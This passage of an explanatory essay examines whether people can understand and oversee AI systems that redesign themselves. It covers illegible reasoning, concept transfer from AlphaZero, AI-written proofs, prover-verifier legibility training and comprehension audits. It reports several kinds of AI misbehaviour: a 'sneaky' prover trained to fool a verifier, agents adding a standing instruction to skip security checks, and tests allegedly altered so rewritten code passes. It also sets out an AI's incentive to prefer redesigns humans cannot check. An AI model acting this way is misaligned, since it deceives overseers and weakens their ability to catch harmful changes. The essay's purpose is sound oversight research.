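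Neither effect looks dependable. The student picks up the trait only some of the time. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of all the weights. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily settle whether LoRA explains the results on its models. On the other hand, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* cites a 2026 finding by Draganov and colleagues that traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover many subjects. But the trait in the standard demonstration is a simple preference, which is much easier to transfer and test for than a complete set of goals.

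Hadley and Gultepe found a way people might detect the signal without reading it. They gave the teacher its trait by adding a known pattern to its hidden state. The updates that a student would undergo if trained on the teacher's data then correlated with that pattern. An auditor might therefore be able to test a dataset for a suspected trait before anyone trains on it.

### Reasoning that people can't read

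A chain of thought is meant to be readable, but people can't always follow it. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose examined 14 reasoning models and found that many mixed strange or nonsensical passages into their reasoning before giving a clear answer.

He then tested whether the strange passages helped. When a model had to answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts were useful. But removing them may also have lowered accuracy by leaving gaps in the argument. When Jose instead had the model answer the same questions repeatedly, he found no correlation between how legible its reasoning was and whether its answer was correct.

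The hosting provider that ran the model may have caused part of the original result. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the experiments on R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, using Jose's code and the same difficult science questions but a different hosting provider.

| | Original provider | Second provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| Highly illegible answers | 29.4% scored above 7 | None scored above 5 |

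Both providers appear to have stored the weights at the same reduced precision, so precision doesn't explain the difference. The post also argued that the illegible text from the original provider did not help R1 reach the right answer.

In the discussion of *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a commenter, apparently Jose, conceded that he should have reported the results more cautiously, perhaps in a blog post about some of them. But he thought the evidence that illegible text doesn't help was not very strong. Such text might help a model reach the answer and still be worse than clearer reasoning the model could have used instead.

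Training can produce strange text even when the problem-solving stays readable. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* trained smaller models derived from R1 on mathematics, rewarding correct answers. Several runs, especially those with a high sampling temperature, produced models that were highly accurate but filled their reasoning with nonsensical words. Some of the same words appeared in separate runs. When the researchers read the text, though, they usually found a short legible passage that solved the problem, so they concluded that the models had probably not learned to reason in a code.

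One participant in the forum discussion *The unintelligibility is ours* compares the odd reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to personal shorthand that has drifted over time, rather than to an alien language. On this account, o3's writing changed because nothing rewarded it for writing as people do. A reader might be able to learn the shorthand or train a model to translate it.

Another participant argues that such drift should decrease as long as the resulting language is less efficient than English, because both companies and good training methods favour efficiency. But the same pressure would favour a notation that worked better than English, if a model developed one.

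## Whether concepts beyond human knowledge can be taught to people

If a model developed a better notation, or ideas that people lack, people might be able to learn them. Board games offer the most direct evidence, because programs have long played chess and Go better than any person, and researchers can easily measure whether a student's moves improve.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, then tried to teach them to four of the world's strongest players.

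### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

AlphaZero chooses moves with a neural network, which judges positions, and a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues defined a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and looked for concepts that motivate a plan several moves long. They represented each one as a pattern of numbers in the network's internal state, and found it in three steps:

1. They took two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and kept positions where the two preferred different moves. Such positions probably involve ideas that the program learned late in its training.
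2. In each position, they compared the continuation that the search chose with worse ones that it considered and rejected.
3. They searched for a pattern that was more strongly present at every step of the chosen continuation than of the rejected ones, and that used as few of the network's numbers as possible. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the comparison.

Suppose the internal state had only two numbers. It is (2, 5) and then (3, 4) along the chosen continuation, and (1, 5) and then (1, 6) along a rejected one. The pattern (1, 0), which uses only the first number, scores 2 and 3 on the chosen continuation and 1 and 1 on the rejected one, so it qualifies. The pattern (0, 1), which uses only the second, scores 5 and 4 against 5 and 6, so it doesn't. One of the layers the researchers searched has 16,384 numbers.

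After finding a pattern, they looked for other positions where it separated the best continuation from the worse ones. They used these positions, called prototypes, as teaching material.

### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

Many of the patterns applied to a single position or matched something people already knew. The researchers first kept only the concepts they could teach to another network. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of a concept's test positions. They trained it on some prototypes and tested it on others. Training the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less.

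The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues built one set of basic patterns from AlphaZero's games and another from grandmasters' games, then measured how closely each set could reproduce the concept. For example, if the concept is (0.6, 0.8) and the grandmasters' set contains only (1, 0), that set can match the 0.6 but not the 0.8, which leaves a squared error of 0.64. An AlphaZero set containing (0.6, 0.8) leaves no error. A concept passed if AlphaZero's set reproduced it with less error no matter how many patterns the researchers allowed.

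The first filter removed 97.6% of the concepts, and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 or 18 in every 1,000.

Some of the 97.6% of AlphaZero's concepts that were rejected may still be teachable. The paper links that figure to the rule for choosing a student, so some concepts may have been rejected because the earlier versions had already learned too much about them. But the study can't show whether people could learn any of the rejected concepts, because nobody tried to teach them. The concepts that passed were also a favourable selection, since a close relative of AlphaZero had already learned them from a few examples. As with the student networks in Pope's proposal, a network's success in learning a concept doesn't guarantee that people will learn it too.

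### Teaching the grandmasters

The four players had all held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. They first attempted four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts to the players. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

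| Player | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a bad trade by the usual point values. Without the pawn on h6, White would be lost. Chess players know each idea separately, but the combination surprised the grandmaster.

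The gains are encouraging, though Schut and colleagues call the study only a proof of concept. The new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones. Seeing AlphaZero's moves may also have encouraged the players to try stranger moves in general, without teaching them a particular concept. The researchers tested for this in the student network by training it on random positions, but they did not run the same test with the grandmasters. They argue that players this experienced already look for unusual moves and so are less susceptible to this effect.

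It is also unclear what the players understood. Schut and colleagues admit that what two puzzles for the same concept have in common may not be obvious, and that their own descriptions may miss some of the concept's depth. One player still went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4 on that concept. People can evidently get better at predicting AlphaZero's choices before anyone can explain the idea behind them, so this ability is closer to prediction than to reading.

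Another chess network fits Olah's guess that concepts become alien beyond human level. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster strength. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. The drop shows that human concepts became harder to find, but people might still be able to learn whatever replaced them.

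### Go players after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence from far more players. In March 2016 AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and superhuman Go programs came out over the following year. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game.

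KataGo, a later superhuman program, estimated the chance of winning after the player's move and after the move it would have played. The quality index of the player's move is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's 52%, the player's move scores 97.

To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that produced a sequence of moves not seen in any earlier recorded game. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game whose first new sequence came at move 10 scored 50.

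The quality of Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, the gap was 0.09 points, even though the other moves had also improved by 0.60 points.

Players could have made some of this gain by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested cases where memory wouldn't help much. Quality still rose when they excluded the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. It also rose for moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games already differ from all earlier games by move 21. Replies to opponents' moves that departed from the program's best line improved too.

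This suggests that many professionals learned something general from the programs, without the careful selection of concepts that the chess study needed. The data can't prove that the programs caused the whole improvement, and they don't show whether the players could explain their better moves.

### Proofs that people digested

Mathematicians want an explanation as well as a correct result. The clearest success of 2026 concerns a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* describes the problem as finding how many pairs among *n* points on a sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while four points that form two equilateral triangles with unit sides and one side in common give five. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than *n*.

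On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), released the same day, gives a "short, digested, human-verified version" of the proof. The proof and a further overview take up about four pages. The nine mathematicians traced the crucial ideas, "at least in retrospect", to earlier human work. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, calls the final proof readable but notes that people had to check it and clean it up.

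Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). The counterexample makes the number of pairs grow like *n* to the power 1 + ε, where ε is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, one of the nine, showed that ε can exceed 0.014, according to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). An improvement like this is better evidence of understanding than a summary, because it requires knowing which parts of an argument can change.

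Liam Price, an amateur, obtained another readable proof by giving GPT-5.4 Pro an Erdős problem about sets that generalise the prime numbers. Physics World reports that mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years without success. According to a passage from the magazine that the forum user Hornbein quotes in *AI Disproves Unit Distance Conjecture*, the model abandoned Erdős' probabilistic approach and reached a correct proof in less than a page. Specialists could follow the proof, although the model's approach was new to them.

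### Proofs that people confirmed without digesting

OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations was much harder to follow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans" and might advance the field after serious rewriting. About two months after the release, Hindustan Times reported that mathematicians were still trying to follow the proof's reasoning.

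Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, on 20 November. He found it with Claude's help and published only about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional proof. The organisation that develops Lean ran its checker and declared "full confidence" in the result the next day. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 53 working years to read the code.

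Mathematicians can even use a result that they don't understand. OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture helped the number theorist Dongryul Kim simplify his own work, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Russian news site Mosregtoday. Nobody had yet verified the proof, and Kim didn't know whether anyone understood it.

None of these cases shows that the machine used concepts people can't learn. The Navier–Stokes proof is long and badly written for human readers, and the Riemann proof is enormous. In the same report Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, calls the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it builds on structures that people developed. The main obstacle seems to be the size of the proofs, which teaching people a few new ideas wouldn't reduce.

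### What changes when the subject is a redesigned mind

In chess, Go and mathematics, a student can test what the teacher says. A player can try AlphaZero's plan on a board and see who wins, and the proof checker Lean will reject an invalid proof however persuasive it sounds. People have no comparable test of whether a redesigned AI still has the goals they want, so they might have to judge the redesign partly by the AI's own explanation. The mathematician Terence Tao warns in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that AI-written proofs "will always look convincing", whether they are right or wrong.

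The chess study also measured learning by how often players chose the same moves as AlphaZero. That makes sense for AlphaZero, whose moves win games. But if a self-improving AI had different goals from its overseers, teaching them to make the choices it would make could leave them worse at catching a bad rewrite of itself.

Overseers also couldn't limit a review to the concepts that are easiest to teach, as the researchers did, because they would need to learn whichever concepts determined whether the rewrite was safe. If a review depended on five new concepts and a reviewer had an independent 8 in 13 chance of making progress on each, the reviewer would make progress on all five only about 9% of the time. The grandmasters also had a lifetime of chess experience, while nobody has comparable experience of how an AI might redesign itself.

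The time available also matters, because overseers have to decide before a rewrite takes effect. AlphaZero stayed the same while the researchers studied it, and the Go players' records cover several years after AlphaGo. Such results give some support to the view that people can eventually understand anything that can be explained, but not necessarily by the time overseers have to decide. Kim can presumably return to his longer argument if the Hodge proof turns out to be wrong, but overseers who approved a rewrite that nobody understood might not be able to undo it.

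## What readability costs in performance and in human time

Even if people could learn every concept in a redesigned AI, the new design would have to be readable, and someone would have to read it. Requiring readability may reduce performance, since the most capable design might not be the clearest. Reading the design takes working hours from skilled people, whom a developer can't copy the way it can copy a model.

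### Training a model to be easy to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the performance cost of readability on a small scale at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

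To make the solutions legible again, the researchers set up a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover's instructions assign it one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong ones that do. The game runs in rounds:

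1. The researchers train a verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones.
2. They train the prover in both roles against that verifier.
3. They add the prover's new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the next verifier's training data. Both models then start again from their original weights.

The reward depends on the role and on how a solution's score compares with the average for that problem. Suppose the prover writes four solutions, which the verifier scores at 6, 4, 0 and −2, for an average of 2.

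| Solution | Score relative to the average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +4 | 4 | −4 |
| Wrong | +2 | −2 | 2 |
| Correct | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −4 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover therefore loses a point for a correct solution that fails to convince the verifier, which pushes it to write solutions that a weaker model can follow. Solutions written in the sneaky role train later verifiers to look for errors that earlier ones missed.

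Those errors became subtler as the rounds went on. In one late example, two people split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet. Each gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet, so they need 2.875 gallons, must buy three, and pay $75 each. The sneaky prover's steps were all reasonable except that it wrote 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons and concluded that each person pays $100.

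In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments of solutions from different stages of training. They judged the helpful prover's solutions from the end of the game about as well as the original model's. By then the prover was much more accurate than the original model, but less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

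The result also supports Pope's proposal to train a strong model to teach weaker ones. That proposal left open whether people would benefit too, or only neural networks. Here, solutions that a small network could check were also easier for people to check, which surprised the researchers. However, the solutions were in English and the mathematics was simple, so people already had all the concepts they needed.

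Readability may reduce performance less than the experiment suggests, because the prover had to use the same text to solve the problem and explain the solution. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model reason however it likes and training a second to write a clear justification of the result. That would be enough for a mathematics problem, since a reader can check the justification without knowing how the model found the answer. A reviewer of a redesigned AI would also need to know that the explanation accurately described the actual design.

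A larger obstacle is that the training needs problems with known answers. Nobody has a collection of AI rewrites labelled by whether they preserved the system's goals, so researchers would have to train on other problems and hope that the clarity carried over. The experiment used only one dataset and didn't test whether it would.

There is little sign that developers have adopted such methods. Prover-verifier games are one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Some reasoning models that companies have released since 2024 produce partly illegible chains of thought.

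### Who has a reason to pay

A self-improving AI that wants to keep its goals has a reason to give up some performance for a design it can check. That reason doesn't apply to making the design readable to people, which may require giving up more performance.

Suppose an AI is choosing between three redesigns, and being able to verify a redesign is worth 2 points to it.

| Redesign | Performance gain | Value of verifying it | Total for the AI |
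|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can check it | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Only the AI can check it | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| People can read it too | 7 | 2 | 9 |

The AI gives up one point of performance to get a design it can check. It won't give up two more for people's benefit unless it values their understanding or people make the other designs less attractive. If the readable design also gained 9 points, the AI would have no reason to avoid it, which is roughly what Pope expected. The disagreement is therefore partly about the size of this performance gap, which nobody has measured for a system that redesigns itself.

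The prover-verifier game worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover performed well but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. An AI checking its own successor is closer to the equal-sized case. If the pattern holds, the AI's checks wouldn't keep its successor's work readable, so people would have to insist on a weaker checker.

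The checker also can't be too weak. When it had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced a poor prover whose solutions were hard to read. As AI systems improve, a checker that stays at a human level might eventually fall too far behind for this training to work.

Developers are already worried about losing some of the legibility they have. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay on the prospect of machines that exceed human intelligence. According to Key4biz's *Capo scienziato di OpenAI avverte*, OpenAI acknowledges in the essay that monitoring a model's chain of thought is becoming less effective. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* quotes Pachocki's view that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly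 at full speed for much longer. In a response also titled *An Alien Mind*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) described the lack of monitorability in OpenAI's newly released GPT-6 Astra as alarming.

Pachocki is unusually well placed to understand the problem, and his warning goes against his company's interest in appearing to have it under control. But Key4biz notes that OpenAI is also helping to lead the race it warns about, and that its proposed solution relies heavily on building more advanced AI to control AI.

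### Too much to read

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts can't understand. A reviewer who could follow any single change might still face far more changes than they have time to read.

A study of 2,135 open-source code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. Programmers usually add code to such projects through pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before someone merges them. By the end of the period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code per quarter.

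Bodkin and colleagues counted how many merged pull requests had a review from a person other than the author, and how many comments reviewers left on specific lines. They separated out "fleet operators", accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter.

| Type of pull request | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments, June 2026 |
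|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77–78% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| AI use detected | None found | 71% | None found | 1.44 |
| Fleet operators | 44–55% | 20% | 1.35–2.23 | 0.80 |

People still reviewed about the same share of pull requests without detected AI use, but left less than half as many comments per line. This is partly because the pull requests got larger. Based on the study's monthly totals, the average reviewed request in this group grew from about 370 lines in March 2024 to about 600 in June 2026. Comments per request fell less sharply, from about 1.4 to 1.1.

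The size of the fall in reviews of fleet operators' work depends on which projects are counted. In repositories that were active throughout, the June 2026 review rate was 44% instead of 20%. The lower review rate for AI-assisted code also disappears when projects are weighted by number of contributors.

Fewer comments don't necessarily mean less understanding, because the code may have needed fewer corrections and the line counts include automatically generated files that nobody needs to read closely. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only "suggestive" of reduced attention. Their method also misses much AI use, so some of the code in the first row probably came from AI. The best-supported finding is that each person now submits far more code and reviewers' comments haven't kept up.

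Bodkin and colleagues collect statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work and at least collaborates on more than 90%. These figures are self-reported, and the share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much of it people read. Google says its engineers approve the AI-written code. Under Anthropic's definition of "leads", a person supervises the task and approves the result, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that this doesn't require understanding the result.

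Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying that he barely looks at raw code anymore and that researchers increasingly depend on models even to see what is going on. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

Relying on AI may also make people worse at reading code. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. Reviewers who write little code themselves could need more time for each thousand lines while the number of lines is also rising.

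### Reading eleven days of work

The large rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, shows how the hours add up. Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in the programming language Zig, and in May 2026 he used AI to translate it into Rust. According to Bun (2026), he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. He and his team work for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

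Root.cz's *JavaScriptový runtime Bun byl přepsán ze Zigu do Rustu za 11 dní* reports that 535,000 lines of Zig became 780,000 lines of Rust in 11 days, at a cost of $165,000. If a careful reader gets through 200 lines an hour, one person would need 3,900 hours, or about 97 40-hour weeks, to read the Rust version. Finishing in 11 days would have taken 45 people reading eight hours a day. At $100 an hour, reading the code would have cost $390,000, more than twice as much as writing it. Also reading the Zig original for comparison would raise the total to about 6,600 hours.

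Root.cz explains that the team kept the new Rust code very close to the Zig version so that people could compare the two, although programmers wouldn't normally write Rust that way. This is a small legibility tax, since the team accepted less natural code to make review easier. Rust also helps reviewers, because its compiler automatically rejects many of the memory errors that had caused problems in Bun.

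A comparison with the original helps only if the original was sound. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, says Bun's main problem was its code quality. He is hardly neutral, since Bun had just switched away from his language. *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, relays his complaint that Bun was relying on tests to show that a million lines of code were safe without human review. He asked why, if the tests were that thorough, they hadn't caught the bugs in the Zig version.

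Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports further criticism that some tests had changed in ways that let the Rust version pass, and that users were finding bugs the old version didn't have. The developers replied that the existing tests passed on every supported platform and that the new version fixed several memory leaks.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, depends on Bun. Techzine points out that an AI coding system was therefore helping to rewrite the software it runs on. The system wasn't redesigning its own model, though. The task was also unusually easy to specify, because the new program only had to do what the old one did. A redesign meant to make an AI more capable would have no original to compare it with line by line.

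### Explanations that go out of date

Reading a system once isn't enough if it keeps changing. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, followed the project after the translation. On 9 July, an automated account that he takes as a rough guide to Claude's contributions had 1,277 open pull requests. By 27 July it had 2,475, an increase of about 67 a day. Even at 15 minutes per review, two people working full time could barely have kept the backlog from growing.

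When ordinary code is updated, reviewers can focus on what has changed. If an update alters 1% of Bun's 780,000 lines, reading the altered lines takes 39 hours. Reviewers may also have to reread code that depends on those lines, but most of what they learned before should still apply. A training run can change all of a network's weights at once, so researchers can't know which parts of an earlier explanation still hold until they test it on the new network. That takes time even when the explanation turns out to be right.

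Human overseers have more work to do when an AI changes its method of improvement. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* warns that such changes may invalidate earlier checks and make human oversight less effective. The survey describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on hyperagents, which are agents that can rewrite their own method of improvement. After being given some misleading test tasks, the agents added a standing instruction to skip a routine security check. Later generations inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds with clean tests. The instruction was in readable form, and a reader could have recognised the problem, but nobody was reading it.

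### Slowing the work to match its readers

Overseers could respond by refusing to use anything that nobody has had time to understand. This might delay work less than the difference in speed between writing and reading suggests. Ten people could have read Bun's new code in about ten working weeks. Lockwood found that Bun still hadn't made a release more than ten weeks after merging the translation. If the readers had started right after the merge, they might have delayed the release very little, although the code would have kept changing while they read.

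Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to enforce such a rule without requiring auditors to read everything. In a comprehension audit, independent experts select a piece of research or engineering and question the people responsible for it, as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The experts give short notice, and the meeting might last 90 minutes. Staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. Every important aspect of the design, the code and the way the work was done must be thoroughly understood by at least one of them.

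In the paper's invented example, software runs many training experiments and automatically passes on the model with the best score. The team leader is asked what happens to an experiment that stops early, and says the software leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague looks at the code and finds that the software instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the others. An unfinished model could therefore win partly on results it never produced, and nobody in the room knows whether this has happened. The team fails, and can't use the software to pass on models until it fixes the problem and can explain how the software works.

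Audits can be fairly cheap because they work by sampling. If a fraction *f* of a company's projects would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a quarter of projects are failing, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failing project, and if a tenth are failing, 22 audits have a 90% chance. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the auditors' initial training and access. That is about a quarter of the time one person would need to read Bun's new code.

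Sampling is good at detecting a general loss of understanding but is unlikely to find one dangerous change. If one of 1,000 projects would corrupt a successor's goals, 22 random audits have a 2.2% chance of including it. Auditors can improve the odds by choosing projects that look risky, but they have to know which signs of risk to look for.

The audits also don't require anyone to explain a model's internals or the root causes of its behaviour beyond what the field as a whole understands. This limit is sensible because every team would otherwise fail. Passing would show that people understood how they had built a model. But a neural network's goals would be somewhere in its internals, so a company could pass every audit without anyone knowing what its newest model was trying to achieve. No leading company has yet tried the audits, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rules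 are immature.

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) proposes involving people from the start instead of questioning them afterwards. Weston and Foerster, both at Meta, want developers to build AI that is good at doing research with people, from choosing problems to analysing errors. They expect this "co-improvement" to be more transparent and easier to steer than autonomous self-improvement. Developers would create tests of how well models collaborate and train models to do better on them, as they already do for programming.

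Weston and Foerster also claim that co-improvement would be faster than AI improving itself without people, because people and AI currently have different strengths. If so, readability might save more time than it takes, since researchers can't contribute much to work they don't understand. But the paper argues for a research direction and reports no experiment comparing the two approaches. Weston and Foerster also expect AI to surpass people in more and more respects. As that happens, people will do less to speed up the work, and waiting for them to understand each step will be more likely to slow it overall.

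People can also take part in research without understanding it. Someone who approves work that Claude "leads" is involved even if they have read little or none of it. Comprehension audits could complement co-improvement by showing whether the people in a project understand the work.

Both proposals are vulnerable to competition, because a developer that waits for its readers may fall behind one that doesn't. Mowshowitz thinks Pachocki hurried to correct misunderstandings that could have started a "race to the bottom on monitorability". Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become more common until the industry has shared safety standards, and he calls for governments to coordinate internationally. Bodkin and colleagues want regulators to eventually require comprehension audits, partly because companies under pressure might weaken voluntary ones.

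A firm requirement would change the AI's incentives as well as the developers'. In the example of the three redesigns, the AI ranked the readable one last. If people refused to run the other two, the readable one would be the only improvement available, and the AI would have a reason to make its work clear to them. This works only if people can stop a successor from running and can tell a redesign they understand from one that merely comes with a convincing explanation.
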